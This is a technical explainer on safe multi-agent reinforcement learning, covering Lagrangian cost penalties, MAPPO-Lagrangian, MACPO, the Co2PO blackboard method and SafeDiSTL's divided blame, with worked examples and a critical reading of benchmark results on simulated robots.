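# Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Global Lagrangian Penalties, Over-Conservatism and Exploration

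## How a team learns under a cost budget

In constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers, called agents, learn together by trial and error to do a task well while keeping a separate measure of harm, called the cost, under a fixed limit. The agents may be robots carrying a load through a warehouse, cars at a junction, or the separately controlled joints of a single robot. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes reward alone, so a team will often speed or collide because its objective doesn't penalize either.

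The usual method subtracts a learned multiple of the cost from the reward and trains on the difference. It is simple, and teams trained this way often stay within the budget. But Patel and Truong (2026) argue in *Co2PO*, which proposes a rival method, that such penalties "react to violations after they occur" and make teams too cautious and explore too little. How far that is true depends on details of the standard methods that are easy to get wrong.

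### The game

At each step, the world is in some state, and each agent sees only part of it, its observation. This is called partial observability. Each agent then picks an action according to its policy, a rule (in practice a neural network) that gives each possible action a probability. The agents draw their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and the joint policy is called a product policy. The environment then returns a reward r and a cost c and moves to a new state, which depends only on the old state and the agents' actions.

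Two totals summarise how a joint policy π performs:

J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  and  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ]

Here E is the average over many episodes, t counts the steps, and γ ≤ 1 is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less. J_R is the expected return and J_C the expected cost. The team must maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d, where d is the cost budget. Any policy that meets this condition is feasible. The condition applies to the average, so a feasible team may still exceed the budget in a particular episode.

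Papers differ on whether costs belong to the whole team or to individual agents. Patel and Truong use one cost for the whole team, as do Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) in *SafeDiSTL*, where tasks include three agents pushing one package past an obstacle. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), who introduced the standard methods in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, gave each agent its own costs, each with its own limit. Each cost depends on the state and on that agent's own action, so teammates can raise it only later, by changing the state. In the paper's example, a car that runs a red light puts the other cars in no immediate danger, but the traffic it causes may create hazards soon after.

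While the team trains in a simulator, the training program has access to the full state, which is unavailable in real operation. It uses this state to fit a centralised critic, a network that estimates future reward or cost from all agents' information. From these estimates the program computes each action's advantage, which is how much more reward or cost the action led to than expected in that situation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which the policy learns from two critics, one for reward and one for cost. After training, the critics are no longer used, and each agent acts on its own observation alone. Because a centralised critic only estimates reward or cost, it does not penalise agents or make them cautious by itself.

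### Turning a limit into a price

Gradient methods climb one objective at a time, and a limit is not an objective. The Lagrangian, a device from the theory of optimisation, folds the two together:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ acts as a price on cost. The learner chooses π to make L large, and λ to make it small. Gu and colleagues give the reason this works in a few lines. If a policy breaks the budget, the bracket is positive, and a growing λ drives L towards minus infinity. If a policy keeps within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, the λ that makes L smallest is zero, and L is simply the return. A learner that chooses its policy against the worst possible λ is therefore left with the feasible policies, and takes the best of them. (Practical algorithms alternate small steps on π and λ instead, and whether that comes to the same thing for agents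 who act independently is disputed.)

Both steps follow from the formula. The slope of L in λ is −(J_C − d), so a small step downhill, of size η and cut off at zero, gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the same rule. For the policy, the term λd is a constant and drops out, which leaves the gradient of J_R minus λ times the gradient of J_C. Policy-gradient methods estimate each of these by weighting every sampled action with its advantage. The two weights then merge into one, the combined advantage:

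A = A_R − λ A_C

If A is positive the update makes the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.01 and λ starts at 0. Three consecutive episodes have costs of 45, 35 and 20, and λ is updated after each. An action with a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 4 has a combined advantage of 1 − 4λ.

| Episode cost | Over or under budget | λ afterwards | Combined advantage | Effect on the action |
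|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | +20 | 0.20 | +0.20 | encouraged |
| 35 | +10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | discouraged |
| 20 | −5 | 0.25 | 0 | neutral |

By the third episode the team is 5 under its budget, but the action still gets no encouragement because λ is a running total of past overruns rather than a measure of the current one. If the cost stays at 20, λ needs five more updates to return to zero, during which the learner is still penalized for cost despite being under budget. The lag can also make the penalty too weak. During the first episode λ was zero, so cost had no weight.

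Under the update rule, λ stops changing only when the cost equals the budget, or when λ is zero and the cost is below the budget. So if training converges with λ above zero, the team's cost equals the budget. If a trained team's cost is below the budget and λ is still positive, training stopped before λ had finished falling.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian, step by step

Gu and colleagues added multipliers to multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a widely used method for teams without constraints. One iteration of their algorithm runs as follows.

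1. The team plays a batch of episodes with its current policies, and the program stores what each agent saw and did.
2. One central network, common to the team, yields the reward advantage of each joint action. Separate cost networks, one for each agent and each of its costs, yield the cost advantages.
3. The program draws a random order of agents. The first agent starts its turn with every one of its multipliers at zero.
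4. That agent makes several passes over the batch, five in the published experiments. On each pass it improves its policy on the combined advantage, then estimates how far its cost is over the limit and moves its multipliers accordingly.
5. Before the next agent's turn, the program rescales the reward advantage by how much more or less likely the first agent has become to take the action it took. The second agent thus learns against its teammate's new behaviour and not the old.
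6. When every agent has had its turn, the program refits the critics to the batch.

The improvement in step 4 uses clipping. The program divides the new probability of each action by the old one, and gives no further credit once the ratio is more than a set fraction (often 0.2) away from 1. This keeps each update small without much computation.

Because each agent begins its turn at λ = 0, its first pass optimizes only reward, and λ can grow only during the remaining passes. Gu and colleagues concede that, early in training, five steps may not be enough to solve the constrained problem exactly, and say that more steps would bring the solution closer.

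### MACPO and its recovery step

MACPO, multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, keeps the random order and the rescaling between turns but has no running price. It adapts an older single-agent method, constrained policy optimisation. At its turn, each agent solves a small optimisation problem for the change Δ to its network's parameters. Write g for the gradient of reward, b for the gradient of cost, and e for the amount by which the current cost exceeds the limit (negative if it is below). With a single cost, the agent looks for the Δ that does this:

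maximise gᵀΔ, subject to e + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The first condition requires the cost, extrapolated along a straight line, to be within the limit after the step. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, since the matrix H measures how fast the action probabilities shift as the parameters change. The region it allows is the trust region, and δ sets its size.

The solution is a step in the direction H⁻¹(g − vb), where v again sets how heavily cost counts against reward. If the cost limit does not bind, v is zero and the step is chosen only to increase reward. The agent then tries the step on its stored data and shortens it until reward improves and the cost limit holds.

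Sometimes no step passes. The straight-line extrapolation may be too crude, or the policy may be so far over the limit that nothing within the trust region can bring it back. MACPO then makes a recovery step:

Δ = −α √(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) H⁻¹b

This direction lowers cost the most for a given change in behaviour. The square root scales the step to reach exactly the edge of the trust region, and the factor α shortens it if the data show that the full step is too long. The formula does not include the reward gradient g, so an agent in recovery learns nothing about the task from that update.

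Gu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the procedure never lowers the return or breaks a limit at any iteration, provided the team starts from a safe policy. The proof uses the fact that a new policy's cost is at most the old cost, plus an estimate of the change, plus a constant times the distance between the two policies in the state where they differ most. The constant is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest cost advantage. With a discount of 0.96, the value in Patel and Truong's experiments, the multiplier is 2,400, so the steps the guarantee allows would be tiny. The practical algorithm averages the distance over states instead of taking the largest, so it loses the strict guarantee. Zheng and colleagues note that real updates can also break the limit because of sampling error and because line searches stop after a few tries.

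In the original experiments, with five random seeds per task, both methods brought the cost close to zero even when the starting policies were unsafe. MACPO lowered it more steadily, and MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward. On no task did either earn more reward than HAPPO, which uses the same agent-by-agent updates but has no cost constraint.

### What is "global" about the penalty

Patel and Truong object to global penalties, and they name MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO as methods that use "centralized critics or shared multipliers". Both methods use centralized critics, but the published algorithms do not share multipliers. In MAPPO-Lagrangian, each agent has its own multiplier for each of its costs and resets it to zero whenever its turn comes. In MACPO, each agent solves for a new multiplier each time and then discards it. Zheng and colleagues, who used both methods as baselines,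 describe them the same way. If anything, the newer methods share multipliers. SafeDiSTL carries one λ for the whole team from iteration to iteration, and Co2PO's equations also have a single λ.

Software can differ from published pseudocode, though. Patel and Truong took their baselines from SafePO, a library of safe learning algorithms. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* describes a multiplier that starts at 0.001 and is updated once per epoch according to the total cost of the current episodes. Its value carries over from one epoch to the next, as in the worked example. The description covers the library's Lagrangian algorithms in general and does not specify how many multipliers a team has. Patel and Truong list a starting value of 0.78 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, so the version they ran differs at least in its starting value from the pseudocode, which starts at zero.

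This matters for the criticism that the penalty reacts too late. If the multiplier resets to zero with each batch, an overrun in one batch adds no penalty to the next. The lag in the worked example occurs only if the multiplier carries over between batches. An experiment is therefore evidence about this criticism only if its code carried the multiplier over.

The word "global" better describes the cost signal. If the environment reports the same cost to every agent, each receives it regardless of who caused it, and separate multipliers do little to change that. Gu and colleagues' formalism allows individual costs, but their test tasks mostly did not use them because the agents were parts of one body. In the Ant task, according to Gu, Kuba and colleagues' code repository, *Multi Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, an agent incurs a cost of 1 if the robot comes within 1.8 metres of a wall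 or topples over. Both conditions depend on the whole robot, so the cost does not distinguish between its legs.

### One robot, several agents

Patel and Truong's main evidence comes from a different set of tasks with the same bodies, in which the danger is speed. These are the *Safe Velocity* tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark collection, which run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A robot must move as fast as it can, but each step above a speed threshold incurs a cost of 1, while all other steps incur none.

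The multi-agent version divides the robot's joints among several agents. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* page, the same robot can be split in various ways, and the developers set speed thresholds by experiment for eight common splits. Patel and Truong used four of them. Two use the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six joints, controlled by either two agents with three joints each or six agents with one each. The other two use the four-legged ant, whose eight joints are divided among either two or four agents. It is more accurate to say that the agents in these tasks share a body than that they share a space, as Patel and Truong describe them. The half-cheetah has a single speed, so when it runs too fast there is one violation, to which every joint contributed.

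In these tasks, reward and cost both rise with speed, so a good team should run just below the speed limit and exceed it only as often as the budget permits. The agents have to discover a fast gait and then learn to restrain it as a team, but they don't have to find anything hidden in the environment. With the usual budget of 25, they may exceed the limit on 25 steps per episode. MAPPO, trained for reward alone, finished with 286 to 806 such steps.

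Patel and Truong write the constraint in terms of discounted cost, with γ = 0.96. But a cost of 1 at every step forever, discounted at that rate, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25, which is exactly the budget, so the constraint as written would forbid nothing. The budget can limit the team only if it applies to the undiscounted sum over an episode, which is the cost they report in their results and the one SafePO's documented multiplier update depends on.

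### Two complaints that are often taken for one

Patel and Truong's abstract makes two claims about the standard methods, which it describes as "often suppressing exploration and leading to over-conservatism". The wording suggests that the first effect leads directly to the second, but each claim needs its own evidence.

A team is over-conservative if its final policy earns less return than another policy that also keeps within the budget. Patel and Truong measure this with feasible return, the best return among the checkpoints of a training run whose cost is within the budget. The amount of unused budget can be a misleading sign of over-conservatism. On the six-agent half-cheetah, with a budget of 25, MAPPO-Lagrangian ended at a cost of about 2 and had a feasible return of 1,778. MACPO ended slightly over budget at 25.3, and its feasible return was only 1,236. Co2PO reached 1,894 with a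 final cost of about 9. By the definition, both standard methods, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, fell short there, and MACPO fell further short despite its higher cost.

Suppressed exploration occurs during training, when the penalty keeps agents from trying costly or unfamiliar joint actions often enough to learn which are worth taking. It can occur without over-conservatism, since a team that explores little may still find a good gait early. A team that explores widely can also end up over-conservative if its multiplier rises late and has not come down by the time training stops.

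The usual figures measure exploration less well than they seem to. Patel and Truong infer it partly from peak cost, the highest cost at any checkpoint, which stayed at 4 or below for MAPPO-Lagrangian on all four speed tasks and reached between 126 and 154 for Co2PO. But each policy acts deterministically at those checkpoints, while exploration in these methods comes from drawing actions at random during training. Peak cost therefore shows how risky the policies had become at each stage, and only indirectly how much the agents had tried out.

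## The view that penalties come too late and hazards should be forecast

Patel and Truong attribute many violations in cooperative teams to agents misjudging one another, as when two robots enter a narrow gap together because neither knew the other was coming. They write that such failures arise from "mismatched timing, intent, or mutual awareness". A penalty is a poor remedy because it rises only after the collision. Since it is one weight on one team cost, it then discourages risky actions by every agent in every situation, though most of these had nothing to do with the gap. The team learns to move less instead of learning who should give way. Patel and Truong would have agents predict costly events a few steps ahead and warn one another.

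### In what sense a penalty is late

The criticism that penalties come too late applies to the multiplier, which rises only after an overrun. It applies much less to the penalty on each action, because the cost advantage in that penalty comes from a critic that estimates future cost. If an action leads to a collision eight steps later, a well-trained critic attributes the collision to that action as well as to the last step before impact. With Patel and Truong's discount factor of 0.96, a cost eight steps away still counts for 0.96⁸, or 72%, of its full amount. So the standard Lagrangian learner already trains on a forecast of cost, which extends beyond the eight steps listed in Co2PO's settings.

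The standard learner has no forecast while it acts, when each agent has only its own observation to go on. If the danger depends on something an agent can't see, such as a teammate about to cross its path, no value of λ will supply that information. With a penalty, the agent can at most learn to be careful wherever a teammate might be. This is the stronger half of Patel and Truong's argument, and it is about information and has little to do with timing.

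The claim that the penalty discourages agents everywhere is also somewhat too broad. λ is the same in every situation, but it multiplies the cost advantage, which is zero wherever all the available actions lead to the same expected cost. An agent far from any hazard should therefore get no penalty, however high λ climbs. In practice, critics make errors and a high λ magnifies them, so some penalty remains. In the speed tasks, almost any push of a leg makes the robot faster or slower, so the penalty does affect nearly every action.

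### Making the penalty itself earlier

Some researchers have taken the complaint about lateness at its word and moved the penalty forward, in work with single agents. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, call the Lagrangian method a "post-violation remedial approach" and replace the multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that grows as the average cost nears the limit. Write g for the predicted cost minus the limit, so that g is negative within the budget. The barrier is then

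−(1/s) log(−g)

where the constant s sets how sharp it is. Just short of the limit a straight line takes over, so that the penalty never becomes infinite. The slope of the barrier is 1/(s|g|), and it does the work of λ. A learner that is 1 unit under its limit therefore pays ten times as much for extra cost as a learner that is 10 units under.

The barrier slows a rising cost before it crosses the limit. But its slope never falls to zero, so a learner well inside its budget still has a reason to give up some reward for less cost, whereas the ordinary λ can fall to zero there. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting gap between their problem and the original one is at most 1/s for each limit, plus a term for a bonus they add near the boundary. A larger s shrinks the gap, but the barrier then acts only very close to the limit. An earlier penalty helps with violations but tends to worsen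 over-caution. Patel and Truong complain of both, so simply moving the penalty forward would not satisfy them.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, put the forecast inside the multiplier's update. Their learner drives a simulated racing car, and their argument is the same as Patel and Truong's: at speed, a signal that waits for the crash comes too late to help. They use CLIP, a ready-made network that scores how well an image matches a text, to compare each camera frame with descriptions of danger, such as a car about to hit the barrier. On a sample drive the danger score rose several steps before the cost did. The update becomes

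λ ← max(0, λ + η₁ (J_C − d) + η₂ (c̄ − 0.5))

where c̄ is the mean danger score over an epoch, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On the hardest track, with a budget of 25, the extra term lowered the final cost from 40.7 to 40.2 and left the return at 63.8. Part of the reason for the small effect is that, with η₂ at 0.01, the term can move λ by at most 0.005 per epoch, or 2.5 over the 500 epochs of a run. And because c̄ is an average over a whole epoch, λ still changes only between epochs, after any crash. Cost came within the budget, at 22.5 on average, only when Tetteh and Fleming also weakened CLIP's signals on frames where its output was uncertain, and the return then fell by half, to 31.8. Their mechanism did better in a driving simulator with moderate traffic, where it cut the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost from 41% to 26%. The 0.5 drop in cost on the racing track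 is the cleaner measure of the forecast's effect, since only the extra term changed in that comparison.

### How Co2PO works

Co2PO leaves the penalty in place and uses the forecast to decide when agents communicate. They communicate through a blackboard, a shared memory that any agent can read from and write to. The description below uses the values listed in Patel and Truong's settings.

1. **Labelling.** Once the program has recorded some experience, it knows what happened next at each point. It gives a step the label 1 if a cost above 0.1 occurs within the following H steps, and 0 otherwise. H is the lookahead, listed as 8. In the speed tasks, where the whole robot has one speed, all agents get the same label.
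2. **Forecasting.** A network, the hazard predictor, learns to estimate from the agent's side the probability that the label is 1. Unlike a critic, the predictor stays in use when the agents act.
3. **Deciding whether to write.** An agent writes to the blackboard only when its hazard probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.10 and adjusts itself so that agents write on about 5% of steps, but it can't go below 0.05 or above 0.95.
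4. **Writing.** The message holds a summary of the agent's state, where it intends to go, a flag that signals whether it will yield, and the hazard probability itself.
5. **Reading.** Each agent retrieves the three messages most similar to its own situation, which the program judges by comparing lists of 64 numbers that encode them. The policy then takes the retrieved messages as an input alongside the agent's own observation.
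6. **Learning.** Apart from the usual terms that fit the critics, training minimises the loss

L = L_policy + 0.5 L_hazard + 0.001 L_write

L_policy is the same clipped loss as in MAPPO-Lagrangian. L_hazard measures how far the forecasts are from the labels, and L_write is a small penalty for writing.

The first term keeps most of what Patel and Truong object to. Co2PO uses centralised critics and one λ for the whole team, and its penalty is as late and as global as the one it is meant to improve on. It adds a communication channel between agents and a rule for when to use it. The experiments therefore compare a penalised team that can communicate with penalised teams that can't, and don't test forecasting against penalising.

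A Co2PO team has to keep its blackboard running in operation, whereas a MAPPO-Lagrangian team can act with no connection between its members. Patel and Truong have not tested how Co2PO scales to large teams. They add that the labels require a cost signal at every step and a hand-chosen threshold, which a real system may not have.

### Returns on the speed tasks

Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on SafePO's four speed tasks and three tasks with separate robots. They trained every method for three million steps, with three random seeds and a budget of 25. On the speed tasks, the mean feasible return was 1,709 for Co2PO, 1,593 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 738 for MACPO.

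Co2PO's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian is 7%, ranging from 6.5% to 7.9% across the four tasks. With only three seeds, the result on any single task is weak evidence. On the ant with four agents, for instance, Co2PO led by 94 points while the baseline's reported spread was ±92. Similar leads on all four tasks are harder to attribute to luck. However, Co2PO exceeded the budget for much of its training, while MAPPO-Lagrangian did not.

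The much larger lead over MACPO is less informative, and MAPPO-Lagrangian is the baseline that matters here. Plain MAPPO, which ignores cost, had a mean feasible return of 866 only because some of its early checkpoints were still slow enough to be within the budget. A constrained method that can't beat those checkpoints has a problem of its own. The gap between the two standard methods also varies between publications. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced both the tasks and SafePO, tested them on the same four tasks. They were about level on the ants, and MACPO was ahead on both half-cheetahs, though over its budget on one.

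### Taking the method apart

Patel and Truong removed parts of Co2PO one at a time to find out which ones matter. They used two of the speed tasks, the half-cheetah with two agents and the ant with four. The table gives feasible returns.

| Version | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Co2PO, complete | 2,054 | 1,468 |
| No blackboard | 1,907 | 1,365 |
| Agents write at every step | 1,915 | 1,284 |
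| No training of the hazard predictor | 1,936 | 566 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, for comparison | 1,904 | 1,374 |

Without the blackboard, Co2PO's return is within ten points of MAPPO-Lagrangian's on both tasks. The hazard predictor is still learning, but it has nothing to trigger, and the whole gain is gone. So communication may account for the gain, and forecasting by itself seems to add nothing. Patel and Truong note that the final cost stayed within the budget, so the blackboard was helping the robot run well more than it was keeping the robot safe, which is odd for a warning system.

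A channel alone isn't enough either. When agents wrote at every step, the return was again close to the baseline's on the half-cheetah and fell below it on the ant. Patel and Truong attribute this to constant messages adding noise to what each agent retrieves. This result is the best evidence for their view, because it suggests that messages help only when something selects when to send them.

It is less clear whether that something has to be a forecast of danger. The ablations don't include letting agents write on a random 5% of steps, which would separate the effect of rare messages from that of well-timed ones. The closest ablation removes hazard training, so the predictor never learns from the labels and the moments for writing no longer follow danger. On the half-cheetah, this lowered the return by 118 points but left the method slightly above the baseline. On the ant, the return collapsed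 to 566, and the final cost rose from 11.3 to 28.2, which is over the budget.

Patel and Truong take the collapse as proof that hazard training is important. But the return of 566 is also far below the 1,365 that the same method reached with no blackboard. If the untrained predictor had merely failed to help, the return should have stayed near 1,365. The predictor seems to have done harm, perhaps because agents acted on messages that contained a meaningless hazard probability. The collapse therefore shows that bad messages can ruin a gait, but it is a poor measure of how much good forecasts improve one.

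### Eight steps ahead or none

A more direct test varies only the lookahead H. With H = 0, the predictor estimates only whether the current step is costly, so it does no forecasting. The figures are averages over the four speed tasks at the end of training, except in the last column, which counts all seven tasks.

| Lookahead H | Final return | Final cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
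| 0 | 1,608 | 19.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,622 | 12.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,640 | 16.3 | 5 |
| 8 | 1,644 | 9.4 | 5 |

Looking eight steps ahead raised the return by 2% and halved the cost. We would expect lower cost with no loss of return if forecasts let a team slow down only when it has to. But the cost went back up between H = 3 and H = 5, and in the main experiment the final cost of a single task had a reported spread of 5 to 7.

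The returns are stronger evidence against the theory than for it. MAPPO-Lagrangian's final return on the same four tasks averaged 1,482. Co2PO reached 1,608 with no lookahead, which accounts for 126 points of its 162-point lead at H = 8. Most of Co2PO's advantage on these tasks must therefore come from the communication or from the different learning rates and multiplier settings that the two methods used.

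The paper also appears inconsistent about the value of H. The settings list H = 8, but the main results average to a final return of 1,621 and a final cost of 12.3, which are nearly the same as the figures for H = 3. Only the number of tasks within the budget differs, with five in the main results and four in the H = 3 row. If the main experiment did use H = 3, its returns are slightly lower than the listed settings would achieve. This hardly changes the comparison with MAPPO-Lagrangian, but anyone who tries to reproduce the experiment will have to guess which value to use.

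### What the legs could warn each other about

Patel and Truong describe the hazards in the speed tasks as "interaction-driven", which is true in the sense that every joint contributes to the robot's speed. But the theory is that agents break the budget because they aren't aware of something, and it's hard to see what that would be here. The Farama Foundation maintains widely used simulation environments, and its *Ant* page documents the multi-agent version of the robot on which such tasks build. Each agent observes the position and velocity of the torso as well as its own joints, whether it controls one leg or two. In the half-cheetah, according to the foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, each agent also observes the position and velocity of the robot's tip.

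Safety-Gymnasium says that it preserves the interface. If it passes these observations on unchanged, each leg can already observe the robot's speed, which alone determines the cost, and has little need of a warning from another leg. The version matters because the original release of the multi-agent ant left the torso out of the observations by mistake, and the Farama Foundation corrected this. A leg may not know what the other legs are about to do. Messages about that would help with the gait, which fits the finding that the blackboard raised the return and was not needed to keep the cost within the budget.

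Similar doubts apply well beyond safety benchmarks. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) audited 37 popular cooperative tasks, including the MaBrax suite, which also splits single robots between agents. One test compared agents that had a memory with agents that reacted only to their current observations. If hidden information matters, memory should help, because an agent can infer from past observations what it can't see now. Memory was needed for high returns in only 43% of the tasks. The audit did not include the constrained speed tasks, so its result is only a reason for suspicion about them. Still, a method meant to fix agents' lack of awareness of each other needs to be tested on tasks where agents lack that awareness.

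### Two robots in one arena

The remaining three tasks come closer to such a test. In the MultiGoal tasks, two ants share an arena and each has to reach the target of its own colour, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* page, level 0 has no costs, level 1 adds eight hazardous areas, and level 2 has ten hazardous areas plus ten vases that the ants must not knock. The ants are also supposed to avoid each other, although the page lists costs only for the hazards and vases. The task sensors it lists detect targets, hazards and vases but not the other ant, so a message about where a teammate is heading could help a lot.

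The table gives returns and costs at the end of training. The budget was again 25.

| Method | Level 0: return | Level 1: return | Level 1: cost | Level 2: return | Level 2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 2.4 | 1.7 | 78 | 1.6 | 83 |
| HAPPO (no constraint) | 10 | 8.8 | 47 | 3.7 | 87 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 6.1 | 1.9 | 56 | 1.2 | 76 |
| MACPO | 0.1 | −0.1 | 76 | −0.1 | 59 |
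| Co2PO | 8.1 | 2.6 | 79 | 1.1 | 71 |

Level 0 is a useful control, though it can't show which method is safer, because every method scores a cost of zero by design. With no costs, every hazard label is 0. Once the predictor has learned this, its forecasts should fall below 0.05, the lowest value the threshold can take, and the agents should stop writing to the blackboard. Co2PO then has neither warnings nor penalties, yet it still earned a third more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, a bigger relative lead than on any speed task. Something unrelated to hazards must have produced that lead. HAPPO, which has no constraint and no blackboard, earned the most reward, and it is the only other method that Patel and Truong ran with Co2PO's higher learning rate.

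On levels 1 and 2, no method met the budget at any checkpoint. At level 1, Co2PO had the highest average cost of the five methods, slightly above plain MAPPO. HAPPO, which ignores cost, had both the highest return and the lowest cost, so the other teams probably lacked skill at the task, which neither more nor less caution would fix. The ablations at this level are also hard to interpret. Removing the blackboard raised both return and cost, while having agents write at every step lowered the cost but left it far above the budget. Removing hazard training reduced the return from 2.6 to 2.0 and did not raise the cost, which was about 75.

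Patel and Truong present these levels as a stress test and suggest that training needs signals that reflect delayed effects, such as when one agent yields early and prevents a conflict much later. This is plausible, because a window of eight steps is short in an episode of 1,000, and lengthening it from 0 to 8 did not help on these levels. But these are the only tasks of the seven in which one agent can get in another's way and the environment penalizes accidents. The theory is about that situation, but its supporting evidence so far comes from robots with a single body.

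## The view that a shared penalty blames the wrong agents

Some teams break a constraint even though every member can see the danger. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three warehouse robots pushing a large package towards a delivery point, with an obstacle in the way. To get past it, one robot has to push the package sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If the package hits the obstacle, the whole team receives a single cost. A shared penalty then discourages whatever each robot was doing, including the forward pushes the team still needs. According to Zheng and colleagues, the corrections conflict and the robots deadlock in front of the obstacle.

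Messages like Co2PO's would probably help little here because, in the simulated version of the task, each robot already observes the obstacles, the package, and its teammates' positions and velocities. Zheng and colleagues instead propose penalizing each robot according to its influence on the collision.

### Is equal blame wrong or only noisy?

Credit assignment means working out each agent's part in a team result. A shared penalty can blame an agent for a cost it didn't cause in a single update, but on average it pushes each agent in the right direction. For example, suppose one robot's actions don't affect the cost. Because the agents draw their actions independently, its teammates are equally likely to make costly moves whichever action it takes. The penalties and credits it receives for their moves therefore cancel over many episodes.

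Because a training batch is finite, adding agents makes it harder to distinguish the effect of an agent's own actions from the variation caused by its teammates' actions. Dividing the cost among agents reduces this noise but introduces a bias. Zheng and colleagues concede that their division preserves the total cost but doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the team cost's gradient. Only experiments can show whether the reduction in noise is worth the bias.

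### How SafeDiSTL divides the cost

1. The designer writes the constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. An example is "the package always keeps clear of the obstacles". Each episode then has a robustness score, which for such a rule is the smallest safety margin at any moment. A negative score means that the team broke the rule.
2. The episode's cost is the depth of its worst violation. The program charges this in instalments. A step costs something only if it breaks the rule more deeply than every earlier step, and then it costs only the difference.
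3. For each agent and step, the program computes how much the robustness of the whole episode would change if the agent had acted slightly differently. It does this by differentiating back through the simulator's equations of motion. Because an exact minimum depends on a single moment, the program uses a smoothed minimum, to which other close moments also contribute.
4. The program divides each agent's sensitivity z by the team's total at that step, which gives the agent's share. If no agent had any influence, the shares are equal.
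5. With N agents and an instalment Δc, agent i pays N × Δc × zᵢ / Σz. The factor N makes the average payment equal to the instalment.
6. Each agent gets its own cost advantage from its own payments, and λ times this advantage is subtracted from the common reward advantage. The policy update is MAPPO's clipped one.
7. The program adjusts the team's single λ by comparing the undivided cost with the budget, so dividing the blame can't make the team look safer than it is.

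Suppose that over five steps the package is 0, 1, 3, 2 and 3.5 centimetres too close to an obstacle. The worst violation so far increases by 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0.5, for a total of 3.5. An ordinary per-step cost would add up to 9.5. The table divides the third step's increase of 2 among the agents, assuming a reward advantage of 1, a λ of 0.6, and cost advantages equal to the agents' shares.

| Robot | Sensitivity | Share | Payment | Combined advantage | Combined advantage with equal blame |
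|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 70% | 4.2 | −1.52 | −0.20 |
| B | 2 | 20% | 1.2 | +0.28 | −0.20 |
| C | 1 | 10% | 0.6 | +0.64 | −0.20 |

With equal blame, each robot receives the full penalty of 2, as it would under the ordinary shared penalty, and the update discourages all three actions, while with divided blame the update discourages only robot A's action.

Each robot's share of the penalty depends on how strongly its actions affect the violation, regardless of whether they make it better or worse. A robot that is pushing the package away from the obstacle can therefore be penalized as much as one that is pushing it in. The robot whose sideways push is steering the package away might even receive the largest share. It can still learn which way to push, because its cost advantage compares its own actions with one another, and pushes that reduce the violation lead to smaller penalties.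 The division thus determines which robots get a strong signal to change, but each robot has to learn from experience which way to change.

The instalments also mean that a package pressing against an obstacle for a hundred steps is penalised no more than one that hits it once to the same depth.

### Robots that stay safe and do not arrive

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on three tasks, running each method with six random seeds. In the transport task, three robots push a heavy package around one, two or three obstacles. An episode is a safe success if the package arrives without ever breaking the clearance rule. The table covers the one-obstacle version and gives percentages of test episodes. "Running maximum" means the cost in instalments. Adam is a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and here it updates λ.

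| Method | Arrived | Kept clear | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| Equal blame, running maximum | 0.5 | 74.4 | 0.2 |
| Equal blame, running maximum, Adam | 8.4 | 75.3 | 5.6 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |

The equal-blame rows are the cleanest comparison with SafeDiSTL because they use the same cost and also have one policy network for all the robots. MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO use a separate network for each robot and an ordinary cost per step, so their results differ from SafeDiSTL's for several reasons.

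With equal blame, the robots kept the package clear in about three quarters of episodes but almost never delivered it, as the deadlock argument predicts. SafeDiSTL earned a return of 126, compared with 59 and 70 for the equal-blame versions, and kept the package clear more often than either. So the equal-blame teams gave up reward without gaining safety, which is over-conservatism in the sense used here.

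Of the standard methods, MAPPO-Lagrangian broke the rule in two thirds of episodes, and MACPO broke it in nine out of ten and never delivered the package. Plain MAPPO had slightly more safe successes than MAPPO-Lagrangian. The gap between 7.0% and 35.6% shows that MAPPO-Lagrangian did badly on this task, but not that it was too cautious.

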